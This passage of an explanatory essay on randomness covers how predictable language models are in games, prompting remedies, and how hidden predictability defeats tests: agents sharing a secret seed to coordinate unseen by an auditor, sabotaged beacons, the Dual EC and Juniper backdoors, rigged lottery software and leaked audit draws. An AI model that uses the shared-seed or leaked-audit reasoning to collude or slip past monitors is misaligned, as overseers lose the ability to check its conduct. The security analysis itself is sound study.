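| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 26% | about zero |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 24% | 4% (could be zero) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 16% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 24% | 11% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 22% | 4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 56% | 14% |

With the tool, all six models could follow a stated probability, but opponents could still gain about 4 to 14 percent against Qwen, Gemini, Gemma and Nemotron. Gemma made the smallest errors in the first task but was among the easiest to exploit in the game. It drew a random number in 98 percent of its decisions when the game was symmetrical, but in only 7 percent when one prize was larger. Nemotron used the tool in most decisions, but with the wrong probabilities. As second player, it chose A 31 percent of the time instead of the correct 12.5 percent.

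An opponent can exploit a model without knowing how it works. Foster compared independent replies to the same prompt, as if two customers had each hired a copy of the same model. When the first player's large prize was $80 and there was no tool, two copies in that role agreed 90 to 99 percent of the time, whereas two fair coins agree half the time. So an opponent could learn the model's habits by playing one customer's copy and use them against another's, at least under similar prompts. Foster leaves open whether opponents who learn as they play would do this in practice.

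Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, tested whether language models choose to randomise in a horse-racing game. Each player has seven horses of different speeds and races one unused horse in each round. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. In each round the system privately suggested a random horse, so a model could randomise just by accepting it. Of five models from 2025, the weaker ones mostly ignored the suggestions, even when the prompt explained that random choice was the equilibrium. The stronger ones followed the suggestions more often when given that explanation, especially against other strong models. Against weak opponents, they exploited their opponents' habits instead of randomising, which can work as long as the opponent doesn't do the same.

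*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared people and six models at a version of rock-paper-scissors. The next move depended significantly on the result of the last round for 36 of 90 people and in 63 of 126 model runs. People and models also played two bots with fixed rules. One bot repeated its move after a win, and after a loss switched to the move that beats its previous one. The models averaged 4.5 more wins than this bot, and people 2.0 more. The other bot repeated its move after a loss, and after a win switched to the move that its previous one beats. People averaged 6.4 more wins than this bot, but the models averaged 6.4 fewer. Neither bot learned anything about its opponent. The models lost to the second bot because their habits happened to suit its rule.

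### Attempted remedies

Some researchers have tried to get better random choices from a model by changing only its instructions. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write down a random string and then calculate their choice from it. A common method was to add up the characters' numerical codes and take the remainder after dividing by the number of options.

Adding helps because it combines many weak sources of chance. If a model picks characters with even codes 75 percent of the time, a predictor guessing whether a single code is even has an advantage of 0.25 over chance. If the characters are independent, each further character halves the advantage in guessing whether the sum is even, so ten characters reduce it to about 0.0005, too little to detect without millions of bits. Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this result, and another for characters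 that depend on earlier ones, provided that every character always has some minimum probability and that the model picks its formula at random from a suitable family.

The method worked well at matching target frequencies. Misaki and Akiba measured the distance between the output and target distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. When they asked DeepSeek-R1 for heads 30 percent of the time, the method reduced the divergence from 0.070 to 0.0015, about the same as for an ordinary pseudorandom generator with the same number of draws. Across five models and five tasks, the method lowered the average divergence in every case except a fair coin with QwQ-32B, where the difference was small.

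They also tested the method against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs that look for patterns in an opponent's play. In 100-game matches, DeepSeek-R1 roughly broke even when it used the method. It did worse when told only to choose at random, and lost consistently when free to choose as it liked. The programs saw the full history of moves, but the model saw none of it, so it could not balance its choices as Foster's models did.

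Small models often get the method's arithmetic wrong, and some models take a shortcut such as using only the first character, which brings back any bias in how their strings begin. The tests also provide little evidence about how well the method works against an opponent who has a copy of the model. In one experiment, Misaki and Akiba set the temperature to zero, so that the sampler always took the most likely token, and found that longer reasoning produced strings that were harder to compress. But at that setting the model and the prompt determine the string, so anyone who had both could reproduce it exactly, apart from the effects of small irregularities in the hardware.

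*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) adapts a standard statistical technique called rejection sampling. An ordinary program tosses a fair coin and gives the result to the model, which accepts or rejects it. To get a 1 with probability 30 percent, the model should accept every 0 but only 3/7 of the 1s. 1s then make up (3/7)/(1 + 3/7) = 0.3 of the accepted results.

The model still has to make a random decision, but its errors have less effect. If it accepts 53 percent of the 1s instead of 43 percent, the final share of 1s is about 35 percent, so a ten-point error in the acceptance rate causes an error of only about five points in the final share. Over 101 target probabilities, the average error of Llama 3.1 fell from 19.6 points to 6.0. The errors of three other models also fell, in most cases by more than half.

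Xiao and colleagues also tried the new prompt without the coin, always proposing a 1. Llama's average error was then 11.7 points, so the wording alone helped somewhat. The models often miscalculated the acceptance probability, but correcting this made the results worse. The effects of wording were generally unpredictable, and the description of the target that worked best for one model was not the best for another.

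Their method cannot turn a model into a source of fair bits, because it relies on the outside coin. If the target probability is one half, the model should accept every toss, so its output is the same as the coin's.

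## How can bits pass every test and still be known to someone?

The choices of most people and language models contain patterns, so opponents can predict them. But even bits without patterns can be known in advance, as Alice knew Bob's list of coin tosses. No test on the bits can detect this, however many bits it reads.

### A live coin and a recording

Two devices each output n bits. The first tosses a fair coin for every bit. The second plays back n fair coin tosses that someone recorded last week, and one participant has a copy of the recording. Both devices produce each of the 2ⁿ possible strings with probability 2⁻ⁿ, because the recorded bits also came from a fair coin.

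If a test on the bits passes k of the 2ⁿ strings, each of the two devices passes it with probability k/2ⁿ. This is true of every test battery, betting strategy and compression program, however long it takes to run. Unlike arguments that a pseudorandom generator is secure, this one doesn't depend on unproved assumptions.

The devices differ only in how the output relates to what the participant holds. Suppose that the participant facing the live coin also has a list of fair tosses, but an unrelated one. For a single bit, the probabilities are:

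| Output | Participant's list | Live coin | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ¼ | ½ |
| 0 | 1 | ¼ | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | ¼ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | ¼ | ½ |

One device can flip a fair coin for each bit while another reads its bits from a list of earlier flips. With either device, the output is 0 half the time, and that is all an observer learns from the output alone. An observer who also has the list can tell the devices apart after a few bits, because the live flips will soon differ from it. But the tester doesn't have the list, and a participant who hopes to profit from it has no reason to share it.

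Passing a test can slightly raise the probability that the bits are a recording. Suppose an auditor initially assigns a probability of 80 percent to a live coin, 10 percent to a biased coin and 10 percent to a recording. If the tests rule out the biased coin, the other two probabilities rise to about 89 and 11 percent. The odds of a live coin against a recording stay at eight to one, however much more output the auditor tests.

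An auditor can restart the device and compare its outputs, as the restart test in the American standard does. This test will catch a device that returns to the start of its recording whenever it is switched on. A device that resumes where it stopped will not repeat until the recording runs out. A one-terabyte disk holds eight trillion bits, enough for three months at a million bits a second, or for 250,000 years of matching pennies at one round a second.

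The participant's behaviour can also reveal the recording. If Alice wins every round, Bob will soon suspect that she has seen his list. She can avoid this by consulting it in only one round out of fifty and guessing in the others. She then wins 51 percent of the time, and someone betting on her would need about 34,500 rounds to multiply their money by a thousand.

### Two agents who share a seed

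Suppose Bob and Dan must choose their bits independently, and an auditor suspects them of working together. If both played the same recording, the auditor could compare their strings and see that they were identical. They can avoid this by making a recording twice as long as they need and each playing a different half. The two halves come from separate tosses, so their bits match about half the time, as the bits of two independent strings would. But Bob and Dan each have a copy of the whole recording, so each knows what the other will play.

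With a pseudorandom generator, Bob and Dan need to share only a short seed. They could agree on a secret 128-bit key for a block cipher. Bob then encrypts the even numbers 0, 2, 4 and so on, Dan encrypts the odd ones, and each plays the encrypted blocks as his bits. The key is 39 decimal digits long and fits on a slip of paper. Once they have exchanged it, they never need to communicate again, so watching them during the game will reveal nothing.

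If the cipher is as strong as cryptographers believe, no efficient test will let the auditor distinguish Bob's string, Dan's string or the two together from independent fair coin tosses. Both strings are parts of the generator's output, so a test that could do this would also distinguish that output from fair random bits.

The shared seed is, in principle, easier to detect than the shared recording. An auditor who could try every key would find the one that produces both strings, but no amount of computation can expose the recording.

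### Sabotaging a beacon

A random beacon publicly broadcasts random digits that nobody should know beforehand. One proposed use is to prove when someone filmed a video. The beacon's digits control a laser that sweeps across the scene during filming, and shortly afterwards the camera sends a digest of the images to a trusted archive. A forger has almost no time to fake a matching scene unless they know the digits well before the broadcast.

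*Trust Enhancement by Multiple Random Beacons* (Bennett and Smolin, 2002) describes several ways to sabotage a beacon. In one, a dishonest operator generates true random digits well in advance, leaks them to accomplices, and later broadcasts them as if they were fresh. As with the recording, nobody can detect this from the digits.

An honest operator may have bought the hardware from a dishonest supplier who hid a small pseudorandom generator in it. If the hidden generator had a fixed seed, the beacon would broadcast the same digits every time someone turned it on. Bennett and Smolin therefore suggest that the supplier would let the real random source produce the first few hundred digits, and have the hidden generator use them as the seed for everything that follows. The beacon would then start differently each time, but an accomplice who knows the trick could calculate the rest from the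 opening digits.

An accomplice who starts listening late has missed the seed. To help him, the supplier can choose a string of 40 bits as a marker. Whenever it appears in the output, the next 200 bits come from the real source and become the new seed. A given 40-bit string appears about once in 1.1 trillion bits, so a beacon that broadcasts a billion bits a second would reseed about every 18 minutes. At a thousand bits a second, the accomplice would have to wait about 35 years, so the supplier of a slow beacon would choose a shorter marker.

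Bennett and Smolin think later analysis of the digits would probably not expose the hidden generator, because most cryptographers believe that strong pseudorandom generators exist. But the usual guarantee for such generators applies only when the seed is secret, and this beacon broadcasts its seed to everyone, so anyone who guessed which generator the supplier had used could quickly check the guess. The supplier can prevent this by storing a secret key in the hardware and computing the later digits from both the key and the broadcast seed. A tester would then have to open the device to get the key. Bennett and Smolin propose that users combine several beacons with different operators.

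### A trapdoor in two constants

A generator's designer can even make the output reveal the internal state, but only to someone with a particular secret. The best-known case is Dual EC (short for "dual elliptic curve"), which NIST included in its 2006 standard for pseudorandom generators. The US National Security Agency (NSA) first proposed it, and Schneier (2007) writes in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* that it was in the standard only because the agency championed it.

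Small numbers are enough to show how the trapdoor works. The generator based on powers that Bob used earlier replaces his secret number s with the remainder of 5ˢ after division by 17. Suppose he updates his secret number in the same way, but now publishes the remainder of 3ˢ at each step. The constants 3 and 5 are public. The designer also knows how they are related: 3⁵ = 243 = 14 × 17 + 5, so the fifth power of 3 leaves a remainder of 5. Apart from multiples of 17, which don't affect the remainder,

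(3ˢ)⁵ = (3⁵)ˢ = 5ˢ.

The designer can therefore raise Bob's output to the fifth power to get his next secret number. If Bob starts with 7, the first four steps are:

| Bob's secret number | Output (remainder of 3ˢ) | Remainder of the output's fifth power |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11 | 10 |
| 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 9 | 14 | 12 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 |

Each entry in the last column is the secret number Bob will use next. After seeing the 11, the designer knows, without needing the seed, that the next secret number is 10 and that the next output will be 8.

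To make the relation hard to find, Dual EC replaces the numbers with points on an elliptic curve. These points satisfy a certain equation, and a rule for adding any two of them gives a third. Dual EC's constants are two points, P and Q. At each step, the generator adds together s copies of P, where s is its current secret number, and the first coordinate of the sum becomes the next secret number. It also adds together s copies of Q and outputs the first coordinate of that sum, leaving out two of its 32 bytes. The secret relation is the number d for which d copies of Q add up to P.

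Whoever chooses the constants can pick d first and calculate P from it. Nobody knows a feasible way to recover d from P and Q alone on a conventional computer for curves of the size in the standard. The published constants look the same whether or not their author kept d.

*On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014) explains how someone who holds d recovers the two missing bytes. She tries all 65,536 possibilities. About half correspond to no point on the curve, which leaves some 32,000 candidates. For each one, she calculates what the generator would output next, and she keeps the candidate that matches the actual output. According to Schneier, she needs to see 32 bytes of output in total. She can then compute everything the generator will produce until it receives new random input that she cannot guess.

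This is a serious problem for encryption, because the same generator often produces both public and secret values. In TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, a server opens each connection by sending some random bytes unencrypted, and it may use the generator's later output for its secret keys. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues did not know d for the standard constants, so they put their own constants into several widely used programs and then attacked those programs. On a cluster of four computers, the attack on one library from the security company RSA took about two seconds. Attacks on Microsoft's software took between one and three hours.

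Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, pointed out the possibility of a trapdoor in 2007, and stressed that they were not accusing NIST of putting one there on purpose. Schneier wrote that year that whoever produced the constants might have d, that perhaps nobody had it, and that neither NIST nor anyone else could prove that nobody did. He was also puzzled, because a trapdoor this easy to notice seemed a poor choice for a spy agency. In September 2013, newspaper reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden strongly implied that the NSA had designed Dual EC to be vulnerable. NIST then withdrew its recommendation. The evidence against the generator came from its design and from leaked documents.

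Dual EC also has a separate flaw, a small bias in its output that cryptographers described in early 2006. Anyone who analyses enough output in the right way can detect the bias, and it gives everyone the same small advantage. The trapdoor lets only someone who holds d predict all the later bits. Choosing new constants so that nobody could know d would remove the trapdoor but not the bias, and a generator with no bias could still have a trapdoor. Finding the bias would therefore give a tester good reason to reject Dual EC, but would not show who could predict its output.

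### The changed constant in Juniper's firewalls

In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Companies and government agencies used these firewalls for virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry encrypted traffic over the public internet. Juniper said the code could let a knowledgeable attacker decrypt that traffic. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reconstructed what had happened by reverse-engineering dozens of versions of the software.

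ScreenOS had used Dual EC since 2008, with a point Q that Juniper had chosen itself. Before the releases of August and September 2012, someone with access to the source code replaced this Q with another. The researchers found that the change that made the encryption breakable only replaced a few constants. It transferred the ability to read the traffic from anyone who knew the secret number for Juniper's original Q to anyone who knew the number for the new Q.

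Juniper had said in 2013 that ScreenOS was safe from the Dual EC trapdoor because it passed the output through a second generator before using it. This would have hidden the bytes an attacker needs, but the second generator never ran. The program counted that generator's steps with a variable that another part of the code had already set to its final value, so the device sent out raw Dual EC output. The 2008 version had also increased the length of the random value that a device sends openly during connection setup, from 20 bytes to 32. Recovering the generator's state takes at least about 26 bytes.

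To check that the attack worked, the researchers bought a Juniper device and installed a Q whose secret number they knew. They then set up three VPN connections with different settings and decrypted each using only its own recorded traffic.

The researchers couldn't determine from the software who had changed the constant or whether that person had the new secret number, though it is hard to see another reason for the change. They also couldn't find out whether anyone had ever known the number for Juniper's original Q. As far as they know, Juniper's own engineers made the 2008 changes, which the company declined to explain. Juniper's first repair in 2015 restored the original Q, which would have given access back to anyone who held the original number.

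Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues conclude that testing could not have revealed the changed constant, Q, because the output appears to have been cryptographically indistinguishable from that of earlier versions. This is true if the tester doesn't know the seed. A tester who knows the seed can calculate what the generator should produce with the original Q and compare that with the actual output. ScreenOS included a check of this kind, called a known-answer test, which ran the generator on a fixed input and compared the result with a stored answer. Whoever replaced Q also replaced the stored answer, so a tester would have needed a copy of the original answer from somewhere else.

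Certification didn't help either. An accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS believing that it used the second generator, and failed to notice that this generator never ran. The changed constant stayed in official releases for more than three years.

### Predictable lottery draws on three days of the year

The Multi-State Lottery Association, based in Iowa, supplied many American state lotteries with computers that drew winning numbers. Eddie Tipton, its security director, wrote the software. In June 2017 he pleaded guilty in Iowa. FOX6's *Mastermind of lottery fraud admits he rigged jackpots* reports that he admitted manipulating the software so that he could give winning numbers to his brother and others.

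*Criminal Complaint* (Freymiller, 2016), an affidavit by a Wisconsin investigator, gives the best account of the method. Wisconsin had kept its three machines in locked storage after retiring them in 2013, and a consultant named Herb Delahanty examined them. He found a modified program file that took over from the random number generator only if the draw was on a Wednesday or Saturday, after 8 p.m., and on day 147, 327 or 363 of the year (27 May, 23 November or 29 December in non-leap years).

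When all three conditions were met, the file computed two seeds from facts such as the range of numbers in the game, how many numbers to draw and the name of the machine. An algorithm then turned the seeds into winning numbers. None of these facts was secret, but Tipton had an advantage because he knew which ones the file used and how it combined them.

Wisconsin's Megabucks game draws six numbers from 1 to 49, which allows about 14 million combinations. In December 2007 Tipton gave a friend, Robert Rhodes, several index cards of number sets and told him to play them all on 29 December. Rhodes won a $2 million jackpot. He told investigators that Tipton gave him one or two more cards for the draw of 29 December 2010, that he had second thoughts and played only some of the sets, and that one of the sets he left out won. Tipton supplied several sets each time, so he evidently could not narrow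 the result down to one. This may be partly because the machine's name was one of the inputs and Wisconsin had three machines.

Delahanty recreated the conditions of the 2007 draw on the original machines and got exactly the numbers drawn that night: 7, 10, 35, 38, 45 and 49. He did the same for three other draws, in November 2008, May 2009 and December 2010. The numbers look like any others, and even a test that could recognise rigged numbers would have had only four rigged draws to find among the 314 that Megabucks held from the first of them to the last.

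Examining the software could have exposed the fraud, but the inspectors had approved a different file from the one the machines used. Delahanty found that the file on the Wisconsin machines did not match the one the association had submitted for outside verification. There are two accounts of how the switch happened. According to Rhodes, Tipton said that he had prepared the software in front of a video camera while an outside auditor watched online, and had slipped in his own version, which had the same size and checksum as the approved one. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file's contents, normally to detect accidental damage. Someone who can alter a file can often give it whatever simple checksum he wants. An Iowa investigator's affidavit, quoted in *Code let lottery vendor predict winning numbers, police say*, states instead that the code was installed after a security firm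 had audited the machine. Schneier (2016), in *Hacking Lottery Machines*, considers this the most noteworthy detail.

A trial run on an ordinary day would have shown nothing wrong, because the machine drew random numbers then. The inspectors could have set its clock to each day of several years in turn and run the evening draw twice under identical conditions, but nobody seems to have thought of this before there was a suspect. On one of Tipton's dates, the two sets of numbers would presumably have matched, as they did for Delahanty.

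The investigation began with a ticket for another game, Hot Lotto, whose jackpot odds are about 1 in 29 million per ticket. Tipton bought the only winning ticket for a $16.5 million jackpot. Culler (2017), in *Class Action Petition at Law and Jury Demand*, dates the draw to 29 December 2010. Nobody came forward for almost a year. Hours before the deadline, lawyers for a trust based in Belize presented the ticket but refused to say who had bought it. The lottery declined to pay and asked for a criminal investigation, according to Fox Business' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long*. In 2014 investigators released a video of a hooded man buying the ticket at a petrol station, and colleagues thought they recognised Tipton.

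A jury convicted him in 2015, before anyone had found the code. At the trial, prosecutors suggested that he had used a program that then deleted itself, but they came to doubt this after examining the Wisconsin machine. Iowa's Supreme Court overturned the conviction in June 2017 because the state had taken too long to bring charges. A few days later, he pleaded guilty to the wider scheme.

After Tipton's arrest, the association commissioned a security audit, which found that it lacked proper safeguards and oversight. Fox Business' *Memo* reports that the Iowa Lottery's own security chief then recommended suspending four games. The lottery kept selling them, partly because the auditor had found weaknesses but no evidence that anyone was exploiting them at the time. The lottery also pointed out that all the machines Tipton had built were already out of service. It eventually stopped using any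 generator the association had made.

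## What does a mechanism lose when its random bits are predictable?

Eddie Tipton's rigged lottery draws required somebody to come forward with a winning ticket, which risked exposing the fraud. A firm that knows in advance which of its reports an auditor will open can falsify the others without a similar risk, because nobody will read them.

### An audit scheme with a leak

Suppose a firm files 1,000 reports a year and an auditor opens 100 of them, drawn at random. A false report earns the firm 1 if the auditor leaves it alone and costs the firm 20 if she opens it. If the probability of an audit is q, the firm's average gain from a false report is

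(1 − q) − 20q = 1 − 21q,

which is positive only if q is below 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. When the draw is fair and secret, q is 10 percent, and the firm loses 1.1 on average for every report it falsifies. If it cares only about money, it will file 1,000 honest reports, although the auditor reads only a tenth of them.

Now suppose a hidden channel gives the firm a signal about each report before the firm files it. The signal flags 80 percent of the reports the auditor will open, but also 20 percent of those she won't.

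| | Audited | Not audited | Total | Chance of an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 | 180 | 260 | 30.8% |
| **Not flagged** | 20 | 720 | 740 | 2.7% |

The firm stays honest on the flagged reports. On the other 740, the chance of an audit is below 4.8 percent, so the firm falsifies all of them. It earns 720 on the ones the auditor doesn't open and pays 400 for the 20 she catches, for a profit of 320. She finds violations in 20 percent of her audits, although the true violation rate is 74 percent.

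This signal breaks the scheme because it pushes the chance of an audit below 1/21 for most of the reports. It does this even though it is useless by the ordinary standard of helping someone guess correctly more often. Without the signal, the best guess about whether the auditor will open a report is always no, which is right 90 percent of the time. The signal never changes that guess, since even a flagged report probably won't be opened.

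If a weaker signal sorts a fraction s of the reports correctly in each group, falsifying every unflagged report brings the firm 900s − 2,000(1 − s). The firm profits only if s is more than 20/29, or about 69 percent, so a signal less accurate than that does no harm.

| Reports the signal sorts correctly | False reports | Caught in 100 audits | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
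| 65% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 660 | 30 | 30 |
| 80% | 740 | 20 | 320 |
| 90% | 820 | 10 | 610 |
| 100% | 900 | 0 | 900 |

The scheme has a margin of safety because the auditor opens about twice as many reports as she needs to deter a firm that has no leaked information. Once the leak exceeds that margin, the share of false reports jumps from zero to about two thirds. As the leak grows further, the number of false reports rises and the auditor catches fewer of them.

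### Why the failure is silent

In this scheme, the random draw keeps the firm honest and gives the auditor a fair sample for estimating how honest it is. The leak defeats both purposes, so the damage does not appear in the figures she would use to look for it.

From 20 violations in 100 audits, she would estimate by standard statistics that the rate among all the reports is probably between 13 and 27 percent. That calculation assumes that the reports she opened resemble the ones she didn't, and the firm has made sure that they don't. Ten years of the same audits would narrow the range to a few points on either side of 20 percent, which is still far below 74 percent.

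If the leak is perfect, the auditor opens 100 reports and finds nothing, as she would if the firm were honest, so no analysis of her results can tell the two cases apart. Real firms make innocent mistakes, so a record with none might look odd, but a careful cheat can leave a few in the reports it knows she will open. An agency that rewards clean records with fewer audits would also audit this firm less.

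Testing the draw cannot show whether it leaked, because a leaked draw passes every test that a secret one does. The auditor needs evidence from outside the draw, such as a second audit whose selection the firm cannot foresee.

### Newcomb's problem with a coin

Decision theorists' verdicts on problems involving predictors also depend on who can foresee a coin flip. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) starts from the best known of these, Newcomb's problem. Bob can take two boxes or only the second. The first is transparent and holds $1,000. The second is opaque, and a being with an uncanny record of predicting people has put $1,000,000 in it if it expected Bob to take only that box, and nothing if it expected him to take both.

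Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it causes. Bob's choice cannot change what is already in the boxes, so they think he should take both and be $1,000 better off. Evidential decision theorists think he should take only the opaque box, because they judge an act by what Bob should expect if he performs it, and people who take only that box nearly always find a million dollars in it.

Bob might try to get the best of both by using a device that tells him to take the opaque box alone with probability 51 percent and both boxes otherwise. What he earns depends on the being:

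- If the being cannot foresee the device and bets on Bob's likelier choice, it always fills the opaque box. Bob averages $1,000,490, which is more than he would get by simply taking that box.
- If the being can foresee the device, it fills the box only when Bob is going to take it alone, and he averages $510,490.
- If the being leaves the box empty whenever it expects Bob to randomise, he averages $490.

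Robert Nozick, who introduced the problem to philosophers in 1969, adopted the last of these rules in a footnote. His examples of randomising include tossing a coin and letting the choice depend on whether the next object one sees is blue. Under this rule, the being needs to foresee only that Bob will randomise, so Bob gains nothing by keeping the outcome secret.

### Dicing with Death

In an older story by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Death meets Bob in Damascus and tells him that they have an appointment tomorrow. Death has already predicted whether Bob will be in Damascus or Aleppo and written down that city. Bob survives only if he is in the other one. Whichever city he expects to be in, he has reason to choose the other.

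In "Dicing with Death" (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed added a merchant who, for a small fee, offers Bob the result of a fair coin toss that even Death cannot predict. Bob would go to Aleppo on heads and stay in Damascus on tails. This cuts his chance of dying from near certainty to one half, so the toss seems clearly worth the fee.

Causal decision theory never recommends paying to toss the coin. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* reproduces Ahmed's calculation, in which survival is worth 10 and the fee is d. If Bob gives probability x to Death being in Aleppo, then staying in Damascus is worth 10x, going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − x), and tossing the coin is worth 5 − d. The better of staying and going is always worth at least 5, so the coin is never the best option. Ahmed thinks this refutes the theory.

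The coin is worth 5 only because Death's location is independent of how it lands. Suppose instead that Death forecasts the toss correctly with probability a. Bob survives only when the forecast is wrong, so the coin is worth at most 1 − a of the value of survival. That is one half if Death can only guess, a tenth if he is right nine times in ten, and nothing if he always knows. The coin itself is equally fair throughout. (The figure is a maximum because it assumes that Bob would certainly die without the coin.)

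In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) value Bob's life at $1,000 and price the coin at $1. The coin would be worth buying until Death could correctly predict 99.9 percent of tosses. They also consider a version without the merchant, in which fleeing costs $1. Following the philosopher James Joyce's account of deliberation, they let Bob revise his expectations until both cities look equally good. If p is the probability that he stays, and therefore that Death is in Damascus, the cities look equally good when 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000p − 1, or p = 50.05 percent.

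Soares and Levinstein then suppose that Bob picks a city by a mental coin toss with those odds. Bob sees no pattern in the coin, but Death knows how it will land. So Bob dies every time, and almost half the time he has also paid a dollar to travel. They call such a coin pseudo-random, though it only has to look random to Bob and need not meet the cryptographic definition.

Under their own proposal, functional decision theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including in Death's head. On this view, Bob can't outwit Death by thinking harder, since Death repeats every step of his reasoning. He should buy the coin because its result is the one input Death lacks.

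The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends causal decision theory in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*. If Bob's deliberation ends in a tie, something in him has to break it, and Ahmed assumes that Death can foresee this but not the merchant's coin. Schwarz works out the average payoffs, with survival again worth 10, for all four combinations:

| What Death can foresee | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
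|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the coin | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only (Ahmed's case) | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The causal theory does better in the top two rows, and the evidential theory does better only in Ahmed's. Schwarz also doubts the 0 in Ahmed's row. While Bob is undecided, he knows that he will die, so every definite choice looks better to him than staying undecided. But once he settles on one, some other choice looks better. No choice is then stable under the causal theory, which Schwarz admits is a little awkward.

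Lu objects that the story needs to explain why Death can predict everything about Bob except one coin, and argues that once it does, the case for buying the coin is no longer obvious. This is a fair objection to the story about Death. But the explanation is easy to supply for a computer program, because an opponent may have a copy of the program without access to its source of random bits.

### Wagers against a causal decision theorist

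Oesterheld and Conitzer replace Death with a seller who wants to make money. The seller, Alice, offers Bob two boxes at $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75 percent of the time. Any box Bob buys has only a 25 percent chance of containing the $3, so he loses 25 cents on average if he buys one.

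Causal decision theory still tells Bob to buy a box. Alice has predicted that he will buy the first box, the second or neither, so at least one box must contain money. Bob must therefore think at least one box is at least 50% likely to be full. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1.

Bob can avoid losing money on average by letting a coin that Alice cannot predict choose the box. She is then right only half the time, and he gains 50 cents on average. If she predicts the coin correctly with probability a, his average gain is 3(1 − a) − 1 dollars, which becomes a loss once a exceeds two thirds. Alice can profit from much less accurate predictions if she adjusts the prize. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) earns her a profit while still tempting Bob. At 52 percent, the accuracy that a predictor can reach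 against the photon device, she could offer $2.04. Bob would expect to gain at least two cents by buying the right box, but Alice would earn an average of about two cents from him per purchase.

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a causal decision theorist can't always be unpredictable, in response to the defence that a proper one would be. If Bob is a deterministic program and Alice has his source code, she can run it to see what he will do. Even if Bob has a coin, he has no strict preference for tossing it, for the same reason that a player at the equilibrium of matching pennies has none.

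Alice can also discourage Bob from tossing a coin. If she sees him take one out, she empties both boxes. Choosing randomly then costs him a dollar, so he goes back to choosing in his head, which she can predict. As with Nozick's rule, keeping the outcome of the toss secret protects Bob only if Alice cannot tell that he is going to use the coin.

The loss can even be certain. In a second version, Alice offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. Bob knows he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays. He could have refused both offers and kept his money.

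Some philosophers amend the theory so that it recommends only ratifiable acts, meaning those that still look best once the agent knows it will perform them. In Alice's sale, neither buying a particular box nor declining is ratifiable. Tossing an unpredictable coin to pick a box is ratifiable, unless Alice leaves the boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss. Oesterheld and Conitzer find another amendment more promising, in which Bob considers several probability distributions and judges each act by the distribution that is worst for it. Each box is probably empty under one of them, so he buys nothing, and he doesn't need a coin to decide.

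### Does noise ever help a reasoner?

Bob's coin helps him only because somebody else is trying to predict him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, argues that randomness in general helps only against someone trying to predict you. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, he advises readers to be suspicious whenever a proof seems to show that adding noise improves an algorithm.

The algorithm in the title combines yes-or-no forecasts from n experts. Each starts with a weight of 1. The algorithm gives whichever answer has more weight behind it, then halves the weight of every expert who was wrong. Whenever it makes a mistake, at least half the weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls by at least a quarter. If the best expert makes m mistakes, that expert's weight is still (½)ᵐ, and the total cannot be smaller. After M mistakes by the algorithm, therefore, (½)ᵐ ≤ n(¾)ᴹ,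 which works out to

M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ n).

A randomised version gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the weight. On average it makes at most 1.39m + 2 ln n mistakes. With sixteen experts, the best of whom is wrong ten times, the guarantee improves from 33 mistakes to about 19.

Yudkowsky points out that the algorithm cannot learn anything from the noise, since its weights change in the same way whatever it answers. The two guarantees cover the worst case, in which an adversary chooses each outcome to do the most damage. This adversary can predict the plain algorithm's answers, but the proof assumes that it cannot predict the noise, so the better guarantee no longer holds if the adversary gets a copy of the random string. An adversary who also picks the questions could choose ones where the noise makes the algorithm follow a small minority of the weight, and then make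 that minority wrong, so that the algorithm errs while the total weight falls only slightly.

He concludes that noise is worth adding against a smarter opponent who knows the algorithm but not its random bits. In most real problems no opponent is anticipating the algorithm's choices, and he predicts that the version without noise will do better there if some of the experts are better than chance.

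The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt replied in *The Power of Noise* (2014). He accepts the core of the argument, which is that if a reasoner has a probability for everything that matters, the expected value of choosing randomly between two acts is an average of theirs, so one of the acts must be at least as good as the random choice. But he objects that reasoners often have no such probabilities, and that noise is useful in much less extreme cases than a contest with a superior intelligence. For example, someone losing at rock-paper-scissors to a slightly better player can stop losing by choosing at random.

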